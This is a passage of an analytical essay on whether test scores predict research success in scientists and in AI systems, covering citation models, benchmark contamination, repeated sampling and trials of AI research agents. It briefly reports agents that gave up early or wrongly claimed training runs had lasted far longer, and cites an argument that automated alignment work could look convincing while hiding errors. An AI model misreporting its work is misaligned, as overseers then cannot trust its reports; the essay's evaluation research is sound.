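where T is a scientist's total number of papers, H is the number of important ones, ρ is the average hit rate (the share of papers that are important), and u is the individual's departure from the average. The rule allows for perfectionists who publish rarely but well, and for mass producers whom few people cite. But it requires that hit rates, H/T, be uncorrelated with total output, T.

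If the rule holds, prolific scientists are more likely to write a great paper simply because they make more attempts. When each paper has an independent chance p of being great, the chance of at least one great paper among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper has a 1% chance of being great, a scientist with 20 papers has an 18% chance of writing at least one great paper, and a scientist with 100 papers has a 63% chance. The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that can make many attempts at a problem.

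The rule compares different people and doesn't show what happens when one person writes more, so it isn't a reason for scientists to write as many papers as they can. If a scientist with 20 papers split each study into five papers and the chance per paper fell to 0.2%, her 100 papers would give her an 18% chance of a great paper, the same as before.

In 2020, psychologists tested the rule on about 1.5 million inventors, 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries and 20,296 scientists from many fields, using citations to measure quality. Total output correlated with total citations at 0.59 to 0.77, but partly because every cited work adds to both totals. The correlation between output and average citations per work is a better test, and it ranged from about zero to 0.07. Prolific people's work was therefore cited about as often, on average, as everyone else's.

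This is good evidence that the rule holds for average citations, but these are not the same as hit rates. A scientist with one paper cited 1,000 times and 99 uncited papers has the same average as one with 100 papers cited ten times each.

The rule also implies that the number of successes should vary more among productive scientists than among less productive ones, because their individual hit rates apply to more papers. *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* reports this pattern in a reanalysis of data on 50 American neurosurgeons. However, all 50 were eminent, and one of the two measures of quality was whether a paper had been cited at least once, which is a very low standard.

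In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues developed a test for whether hit rates differ between people. It starts from a stricter rule, that everyone has the same hit rate. If that rate is 5%, scientists with 100 papers each will average five hits, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 from luck alone. If their actual hit counts vary more than that, some scientists have better hit rates than others.

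### A stable factor and a random draw

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals and kept the 2,887 who had careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and a paper at least every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received from other papers in those journals within ten years.

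Sinatra and colleagues first looked at where each physicist's most cited paper came in the sequence of that physicist's papers. It was equally likely to be anywhere, so if a physicist had written 50 papers, the first and the last each had a one in 50 chance of being the most cited. They call this the random-impact rule. Most physicists' most cited papers appeared in the first 20 years of their careers, but the same was true after the researchers shuffled the citations among each person's papers. The timing therefore depended on when people wrote the most papers.

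The random-impact rule does not hold in every group. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the rule held for scientists in general but not for faculty members in the 11 years around their tenure decision. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the biggest successes in open-source software came slightly earlier than chance would predict.

The rule is also evidence against one form of cumulative advantage, in which fame makes all of a scientist's later papers more cited. If that happened, the best paper would tend to come late, unless something else offset the effect. Sinatra and colleagues found no difference in average citations between the papers before a physicist's best one and those after it. But the physicists with the most successful top papers almost tripled their yearly output over their careers. Success may therefore lead scientists to write more papers rather than better ones.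 The cause may also run the other way, since people who write more papers have more chances of a very successful one.

Sinatra and colleagues then tried a model in which luck decides everything except how many papers a person writes. It failed because some physicists consistently had more citations per paper than others with the same output. Their preferred model adds a personal factor:

c = Qp

Here c is the number of citations to a paper, p is a random draw for each project, and Q is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. A project with p = 10 would bring 15 citations to someone with a Q of 1.5 and 100 to someone with a Q of 10.

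To estimate Q, one averages the natural logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracts 0.92 (the average logarithm of p among these physicists), and raises e to the result. Using logarithms limits the effect of one lucky paper. Suppose a scientist has five papers with 2, 5, 8, 20 and 100 citations. The logarithms average 2.40, so Q is e^1.48, or about 4.4. If the top paper had 1,000 citations instead of 100, the average citation count would rise from 27 to 207, but Q would rise only to 6.9.

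The estimated variance was 0.93 for the logarithm of p (luck) and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q. Stable differences between physicists therefore explain about 18% of the variance in the logarithm of a paper's citations, and luck explains the rest. A physicist one standard deviation above average on Q gets 1.6 times as many citations as an average physicist would for the same project, while one standard deviation more luck brings 2.6 times as many.

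These numbers also provide some evidence against the equal-odds rule. Sinatra and colleagues' variances and covariance imply a correlation of 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and output, though they describe the two as only slightly associated. On average, a physicist with twice as many papers had a Q about 21% higher. The 2020 test found almost no relationship, perhaps because it used ordinary averages, which depend heavily on a few very highly cited papers.

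*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields, and to films, music and books. Luck's share of the variance in science ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to about 56% in astronomy, well below the 82% for the physicists. Range restriction may explain part of the gap, because the physicists had all sustained careers of at least 20 years and so probably differed less in Q than scientists in general.

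### How many papers an estimate needs

Janosov and colleagues point out that on a logarithmic scale, the Q model has the same form as the classical theory of test scores. Each paper is like one question on a test, with Q as the true score and luck as the error. We can therefore use the variances for the physicists to calculate how reliable an estimate of Q is after a given number of papers. The last column of the table shows how often the estimates would put two randomly chosen physicists in the right order.

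| Papers | Reliability of the estimate | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 93% |

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. But with a variance of 0.93 for luck, the standard error of log Q after 20 papers is 0.96/√20, or about 0.22. That is an error of more than 20% in Q, and cutting it to 10% would take about 93 papers. They presumably defined the error differently.

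By either calculation, Q is of little use for choosing doctoral students, because they have usually published nothing. Even for a postdoctoral applicant with five papers, luck accounts for almost half of the differences between their record and other people's.

The model's error ranges were also too narrow. Sinatra and colleagues used each physicist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers. The actual value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists, compared with the 95% or so expected if the model had estimated its uncertainty correctly. When they used the first 50 papers to predict the h-index after 70, the figure was 81%. The h-index is also cumulative, so an early value partly predicts a later one.

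### What Q measures

Q seems to stay the same over a scientist's career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of the career was no larger than chance would produce. This stability could reflect talent, but it could also reflect a steady advantage such as a permanent post in a famous laboratory. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected education, institution or other circumstances.

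Simkin showed that citation records can look like this even when all scientists are equally talented. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. The simulated authors mostly copied citations from other people's reference lists, and were more likely to copy a citation if the cited scientist already had many citations. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations were independent of the author, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

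Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues held the wrong quantity fixed when they calculated one of the luck-only model's curves. The curve relates the citations of a physicist's best paper to the average for the rest of their papers. With the correct curve, the Q model still fits Simkin's simulated data better, but by much less.

His simulation shows that a skewed distribution of citations isn't proof of talent. But all the simulated papers appear at the same time, so the simulation can't show whether copying would also produce the patterns in the physicists' careers, where the best paper came at a random point and Q stayed the same from the first half to the second.

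Citations reflect merit in mathematics to some extent, although most mathematicians who do outstanding work are not among the most highly cited scientists. Simkin found six of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, in a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. That is 27% of the winners, compared with under 1% of all mathematicians. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, was not on the list.

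Researchers disagree about the link between popularity and quality in film, music and publishing. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argues that Q reflects promotion more than the quality of the work. But Janosov and colleagues write that average ratings of films and books correlate highly with the popularity counts they used.

### Hot streaks

A constant Q implies that a scientist's papers succeed independently of each other, but *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2018) found that their successes are not entirely independent. It covered 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. Each of a scientist's three most cited papers was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers, but the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be next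 to each other as chance would predict.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues proposed that people have a usual level of performance and a period when they do better. They estimated that 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and that 68% of those had only one. The streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years and began at a random point in the career, so successes can cluster even though the position of the best paper is random. Scientists wrote no more papers than usual during a streak.

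The clustering appears to be real, since *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) reports it in a different database. But the effect is smaller than the name suggests. In a career of 50 papers, the top two will be next to each other 4% of the time by chance, and 1.57 times that is about 6%.

The estimate that 90% of scientists have a hot streak is also weaker evidence than the clustering, because it depends on a model that fits the start and end of each streak to the data. Even a random sequence usually contains a stretch that looks better than the rest. The longest runs of above-median papers are more convincing evidence, because they were longer in real careers than in careers with the papers shuffled.

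Liu and colleagues suggest that creativity itself changes during a streak. A simpler possibility is that one lucky discovery leads to several papers that other scientists cite together. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) later found that people tend to explore before a streak begins.

Whatever the cause, a committee that hires someone after three excellent papers in a row should expect the next ones to be less successful. Similarly, a scientist who has not yet had a streak may look worse now than she will later.

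### Limits on forecasts

When success is this uneven, average performance is a poor guide to the rare results that matter most. In the Q model, a physicist whose Q is two standard deviations above a typical physicist's gets about 2.5 times as many citations for a typical paper. But her chance of passing 200 citations with any one paper is about 25 times as high, at 0.43% compared with 0.017%. Finding people with a high Q is therefore more valuable than you would expect from comparing average papers. Even so, she would have only a 35% chance of passing 200 citations at least once in 100 papers.

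Average test scores can also be misleading if output is the product of several abilities, as Shockley thought. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at seven of the eight abilities, but only a fiftieth as good at finding problems, would have a 32% higher average but produce only a third as much. A committee that believed the model should consider an applicant's lowest score as well as the average. A weakness may do less damage in a team, because a collaborator can often supply what one person lacks.

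The product model also implies that any single ability will be a weak predictor of output. If all eight abilities varied equally and were unrelated, a perfect test of one would correlate at only 0.35 with the logarithm of output. A test of reasoning could therefore predict output poorly even if reasoning were essential to research.

Luck lowers the correlation further. With the physicists' variances, someone who knew every physicist's Q exactly could predict the logarithm of a single paper's citations with a correlation of only 0.43, or about 0.69 for the best of 30 papers. An admissions test that correlated at 0.3 with the logarithm of Q would correlate at about 0.13 with the success of one paper and 0.21 with that of the best of 30. In the wider group that Janosov and colleagues studied, with luck's share at 55%, the correlation between Q and a single paper's success would be 0.67 instead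 of 0.43.

These limits apply to predictions based on a scientist's stable qualities. "Luck" in the Q model includes everything else that differs between papers, such as the choice of project and co-authors, and people can sometimes judge those in advance. For example, NIH reviewers' scores predicted citations even among applicants with similar records, so a funder can predict somewhat better by judging the project as well as the person.

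## Which lessons about people carry over to AI systems

Component tests, which measure one skill at a time, only weakly predict how well scientists do research. AI systems' component scores come from similar tests, and in some cases from the same exams. This suggests that those scores should only weakly predict how well AI systems do research.

The first premise, that component scores predict research only weakly in people, is roughly right. But some of that weakness came from studying only students who had already been selected, and from the role of luck in short lists of papers. Neither has to affect AI systems in the same way. The premise that AI component tests resemble human ones is harder to defend. Some differences between models and doctoral applicants suggest that component scores predict research even less well for AI than for people, and others suggest that they predict it better.

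### Skills that separate in models

A test of one skill can help predict how well a person will do a whole job because skills tend to go together in people. A student who can explain what a control group is for will usually notice when an experiment lacks one, so an examiner can judge both skills from the explanation alone. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this inference works for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people do. A model might define a control group correctly and then design a study without one, a mistake few people who could give the definition would make. The paper reports high rates of such failures, even in models with high benchmark scores.

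*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises the related objection that test developers calibrate an exam on a particular human population, so the same score may mean something different for a candidate outside it.

Skills seem to go together even more closely in models than in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) estimated that a general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in models' total scores, compared with somewhere in the 80s for human intelligence tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40–60% for people.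 But the result depends on the models and tests, since *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found that three factors were needed to describe its data.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculated that the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, amount to only 1.7 independent measures. This count would be 1 if all six ranked the models identically and 6 if they were equally informative and unrelated. For two tests with equally spread scores that correlate at r, it equals 2/(1 + r²), so two tests that correlate at 0.5 count as 1.6 measures.

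Benchmarks with different names may measure much the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models no more alike than two benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* recommends checking convergent validity (whether tests of the same ability agree) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different abilities agree less), as the Sternbergs did for their tests of scientific reasoning. The capability benchmarks in the 2026 study mostly pass the first check and fail the second.

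Part of the explanation may be that models don't get tired or lose concentration, which makes their scores unusually reliable. The method of testing also matters. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks shared a score format, such as multiple choice, was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked the models than whether they shared a concept.

A strong general factor therefore shows that a model's score on one benchmark is a good predictor of its score on another, but not that either score predicts how well the model chooses a problem or abandons a failed approach. Few of these benchmarks test those skills, and Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that required more than one exchange with the model. We have some reason to expect people's unmeasured skills to accompany their measured ones, but we would need separate evidence to expect the same of models.

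### Test questions in the training data

A test also loses validity if candidates have already seen the questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks, human exams or other existing sources, which makes it more likely that the material was in the models' training data. They warn that this contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Models do markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals. Even without a leak, a benchmark can lose validity because developers keep the training methods that raise its scores.

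Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for the wording of test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which present the same task in different words. For example, one test question is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this, with different wording and code.

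Researchers searched a 1% sample of the main training text of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and all of its later training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data they searched, as did 76% of the programming contest problems they checked. No standard filtering method they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

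Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much such duplicates help. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. At the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 duplicates per 10,000 items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve, which suggests that the model had become better at MuSR but not at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on those puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement.

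*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found an effect of similar size from exact copies of test questions. A model trained on the test questions averaged 53% on six benchmarks, compared with 42% for one trained on a similar amount of clean data. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61%, so a high score can also come from training on much more clean data.

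Human applicants practise for exams, much as AI models may see test questions in training, which is called contamination. A gain of ten points on every score leaves the correlation with research unchanged, but uneven gains weaken it. Suppose contamination adds an amount to each model's score that varies with a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to anything else. If the models' real skills have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.5 falls only to 0.49. If the models are closely matched and their real skills have a standard deviation of 4 points, the same correlation falls to 0.31. Contamination is therefore a serious problem when choosing between the latest models, but a minor one when comparing them with models from several years ago.

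### Correlations across generations of models

Studies of AI often put very weak and very strong models in one sample, whereas applicants to a doctoral programme span a narrower range of ability. Suppose a study covers equal numbers of models from two generations. The older models average 20 on a component test and 10 on a measure of research, and the newer ones average 80 and 60. Within each generation, the two measures are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10.

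The overall averages are 50 on the test and 35 on research, so the generations lie 30 points either side of the average on the test and 25 points either side on research. The average product of the distances from the mean is 30 × 25, or 750. The variance is 30² + 10² = 1,000 for the test and 25² + 10² = 725 for research. The correlation across all the models is therefore

r = 750 / √(1,000 × 725) ≈ 0.88

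This pooled correlation is far higher than almost any validity in the research on people, yet the test is useless for choosing between two models of the same generation. The correlation depends on how far apart the generations are. It would be 0.50 if they differed by only 20 points on each measure, and 0.20 if they differed by 10.

The 0.88 is correct. An evaluator who knew only that a model had scored 80 could rightly infer that it was probably one of the newer models and better at research than the older ones. Admissions committees rarely face such an easy comparison, so in this respect component scores can predict more about AI systems than about people.

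But predicting a model's research score from its test score depends on the test score having risen for the usual reasons. The best-fit line across all the models predicts a research score of 57.5 for a test score of 80. If a developer trained an old model on the test until it reached 80, the line would still predict 57.5, but we would have no reason to expect a research score much above 10.

Krakauer points out that pooling early and late models has the same effect on correlations between benchmarks, because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. When he separated the models by period, the average correlation among four benchmarks was 0.90 for releases from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for the next six months and 0.43 after that. The last figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence of a decline. Desai and colleagues also split their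 sample by release date, and in both halves benchmarks for different capabilities were as closely related as benchmarks for the same one. But each half mixed strong and weak models, so this result doesn't show whether the same is true among models of similar ability.

Comparing only the newest models introduces range restriction again, because their scores are close together. Selection can also make correlations negative. Scores on MuSR and a mathematics benchmark correlated at about 0.5 across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, but at −0.64 among 188 models with more detailed published results.

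Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But after they controlled for size, the correlation was still 0.32 across the leaderboard and about −0.63 in the smaller group, so size can't fully explain the reversal. Well-known models were overrepresented in the smaller group. If a model can become well known by excelling at either mathematics or another kind of reasoning, collider bias would lower the correlation, as it does among admitted students.

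### Many attempts and one judge

Under the equal-odds rule, scientists who produce more work have more chances of a success. The same applies to AI systems, and an evaluator can run a hundred copies of one on the same problem, whereas a scientist has only one career. Each extra attempt also costs far less than it would with a scientist. A system with a low average score could therefore be a productive researcher.

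However, someone must find the successful attempt among the failures. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that as models made more attempts, they produced at least one correct answer to more problems. On mathematics word problems, the researchers tried choosing the most common answer or the one that another model rated highest. At best, the extra attempts raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 40.5% to 41.4%.

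Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that an imperfect checker limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, the chance that this answer is correct is

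p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts can't raise the limit. The table shows how often the accepted answer is correct.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% | Accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Repeated attempts therefore help most where checking is almost perfect, as with a formal proof or a program that must run faster. Much research can't be checked that reliably, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees show.

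A poor judge is still useful when results vary gradually in quality instead of being right or wrong. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts will average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a judge's scores correlate with quality at only 0.5, its top pick would still average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

Copies of one system also share its weaknesses. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest, so its average success rate is 10%. If every problem had a 10% chance of being solved, 50 attempts at each would solve over 99% of them, but this system will never solve more than half, however many attempts it makes. A university department has less of this problem, because its members trained in different places and make different mistakes.

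Rerunning a system can also remove much of the luck that makes human research so hard to predict. In the earlier example of short trial projects, one project correlated at no more than 0.45 with a researcher's long-run performance, but the average of 20 would correlate at up to 0.91. A student can't repeat her first project 20 times under the same conditions, because she would learn from each attempt, but a model that keeps no memory between runs starts every attempt from the same point. The main obstacle is the cost of computing and expert judges for whole projects.

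Evaluators also need to know about every run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept a bad paper 5% of the time, a developer who submits 20 bad papers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Persistence in AI agents

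Short tests don't measure persistence in people or in AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps without help. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. Both agents in the main experiment left more than half of the money unspent, although they could check their spending and had instructions to use what remained. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. An agent built with a different model and different software mostly repeated these failures.

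Agents may also stop because they misjudge time. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents sometimes mistook a process's total computing time for elapsed time. In four cases, an agent ended a training run early after claiming it had lasted 13 to 42 times longer than it really had.

These failures look like a lack of conscientiousness, but an agent's persistence may be less stable than a person's. We can treat conscientiousness in people as a trait that lasts for years, so a questionnaire in graduate school can help a little in forecasting a career. An agent's persistence depends on its training, tools and budget, and its developers can change all of these in a new version. For example, showing the agent a reliable clock might prevent the timing mistakes. A measure of persistence may therefore be accurate for one version and useless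 for the next, even if both have the same name.

On the other hand, developers can't simply increase an agent's persistence. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent another 12 hours and $10 to continue its best run on each of several research tasks. The results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. A human project needs someone who keeps working and also notices when to change direction, but extra time only helps with the first of these.

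Another difference is that scientists carry what they learn from one project to the next, while many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) let five agents keep information from earlier tasks. All five made faster progress on average, mainly because they found a valid solution sooner, but their final results did not consistently improve.

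### What carries over

The lessons that follow from algebra apply to AI systems as much as to people, because they hold for any set of scores. Noise weakens correlations, and selection can hide or reverse them. A second test adds little if it overlaps with the first. A poor measure of success can make a good test look useless or a bad one look good.

We have no reason to expect correlations measured in people to be the same size in AI systems. The GRE quantitative score's correlation of 0.08 with research output comes from students whom committees had selected, whose skills had developed together, and whose output also depended on money, supervisors and luck. The human results show that high scores on component tests aren't enough to establish research ability, but they don't establish that AI systems' component scores predict research weakly.

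A few lessons are about research itself, such as Shockley's idea that one weak ability can cancel the benefit of the others. If a project has eight steps and an AI system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete 43% of projects. If its chance at one step falls to 10%, it will complete only about 5%, although its average across the steps is still 80%. This matters more for AI if its skills are less correlated than a person's, because we can then infer less about its weakest step from its strengths.

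To find out how well component scores predict AI research, evaluators would have to give models of the same generation both component tests and whole projects. The shortage of models is a serious obstacle. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* (2026) notes that with 15 models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. A study of that size would have about a one in five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and a reliable test would need roughly 85 models. Rerunning the same 15 models would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't increase the number of models.

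## How component scores have compared with AI research performance

No published study yet seems to have given many models of one generation both component tests and whole projects. But several trials from 2025 and 2026 compare AI systems' performance on part of the research process with experts' judgments of the finished work. Some of the figures need more caution because they come from the companies that build the models, which choose what to measure and publish.

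### Two unpublished research questions

The trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, came closest to testing whole projects. The research questions came from two NeurIPS submissions that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

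The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the agent software. Before the trial, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research itself was much weaker, as the reviewers' scores show.

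| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-change paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and, when the hypotheses failed, gave up on them too soon. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

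The agents also got good criticism from their own AI reviewer, which rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds of revision and named many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An evaluator who tested coding, literature review, hypothesis generation and criticism separately might therefore have given these agents good marks on all four. The mark for criticism would be the least certain, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well on these two papers.

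The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some leading members of the team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check its interpretation. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also produced no new contribution. Two questions are enough to show that an agent can do the engineering and still fail at the research, but too few to estimate how often this happens. The team plans to test more papers with newer models.

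### Ideas before and after the experiments

Another component of research is having good ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas that experts rate highly before they are carried out also lead to good research. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea about language processing to carry out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas had come from.

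The table compares these reviews with the scores that experts had given the same ideas before anyone tried them. All scores are out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

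The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before the experiments, but the AI ideas' scores then fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas scored higher afterwards, though those differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

Si and colleagues also found that an idea's score before execution usually correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. These results are rough, because a correlation based on 24 ideas has a margin of error of about ±0.4 and noise in the reviews weakens the correlation. The drop in average scores after execution is more informative, because random noise would not have lowered the AI ideas' scores so much more than the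 human ideas' scores. A test that scored only written ideas would have overrated Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with people. That model dates from 2024, and later models may do better.

### Code that passes its tests

Scores for code can be too high in a similar way. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a reported problem, and counts the model's fix as a success if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four project maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

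To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, counted as 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores.

Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. They also saw differences between models that the tests did not detect. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems respectively, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

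The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after comments, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Scores that are too high can still rank models correctly, as they would if maintainers accepted exactly half of every model's passing fixes, but five models are too few to estimate how closely the ranking by test scores matches the ranking by maintainers' decisions.

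### Research with a score to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI systems can combine component skills into successful research. Two of the three researchers work at or with Anthropic, so the figures come partly from the model's developer. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the trial on unpublished questions. Each team of five agents tried to train a small language model out of one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with whatever the user believes.

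Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours and could see what the other agents had tried. For all ten kinds of bad behaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved the small model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

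Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers saw no results and had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scoring had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points too high. The results on the unseen benchmark are more convincing because the agents could not choose their methods to suit it.

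Opus 4.8 therefore did well at one kind of research and badly at another. Its component scores were the same in both cases, so those scores alone could not have predicted both results. Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. In the alignment trial, the agents could tell from a number which methods to drop, whereas the agents with unpublished questions had to judge for themselves. The two trials also used different agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

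Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an earlier project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

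In a narrower test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how slow the starting code is, and that it does not represent a real-world training speedup.

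Code that runs 52 times as fast does not make research 52 times as fast. If writing code and running experiments took up half of a project's time, a system that did both instantly would only double the project's pace, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

AI systems that succeed at research with a clear score may not succeed at research without one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

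### What developers report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on their models' contributions to the companies' own research. Unlike most benchmarks, these figures cover real work on current problems, but outsiders can't check them.

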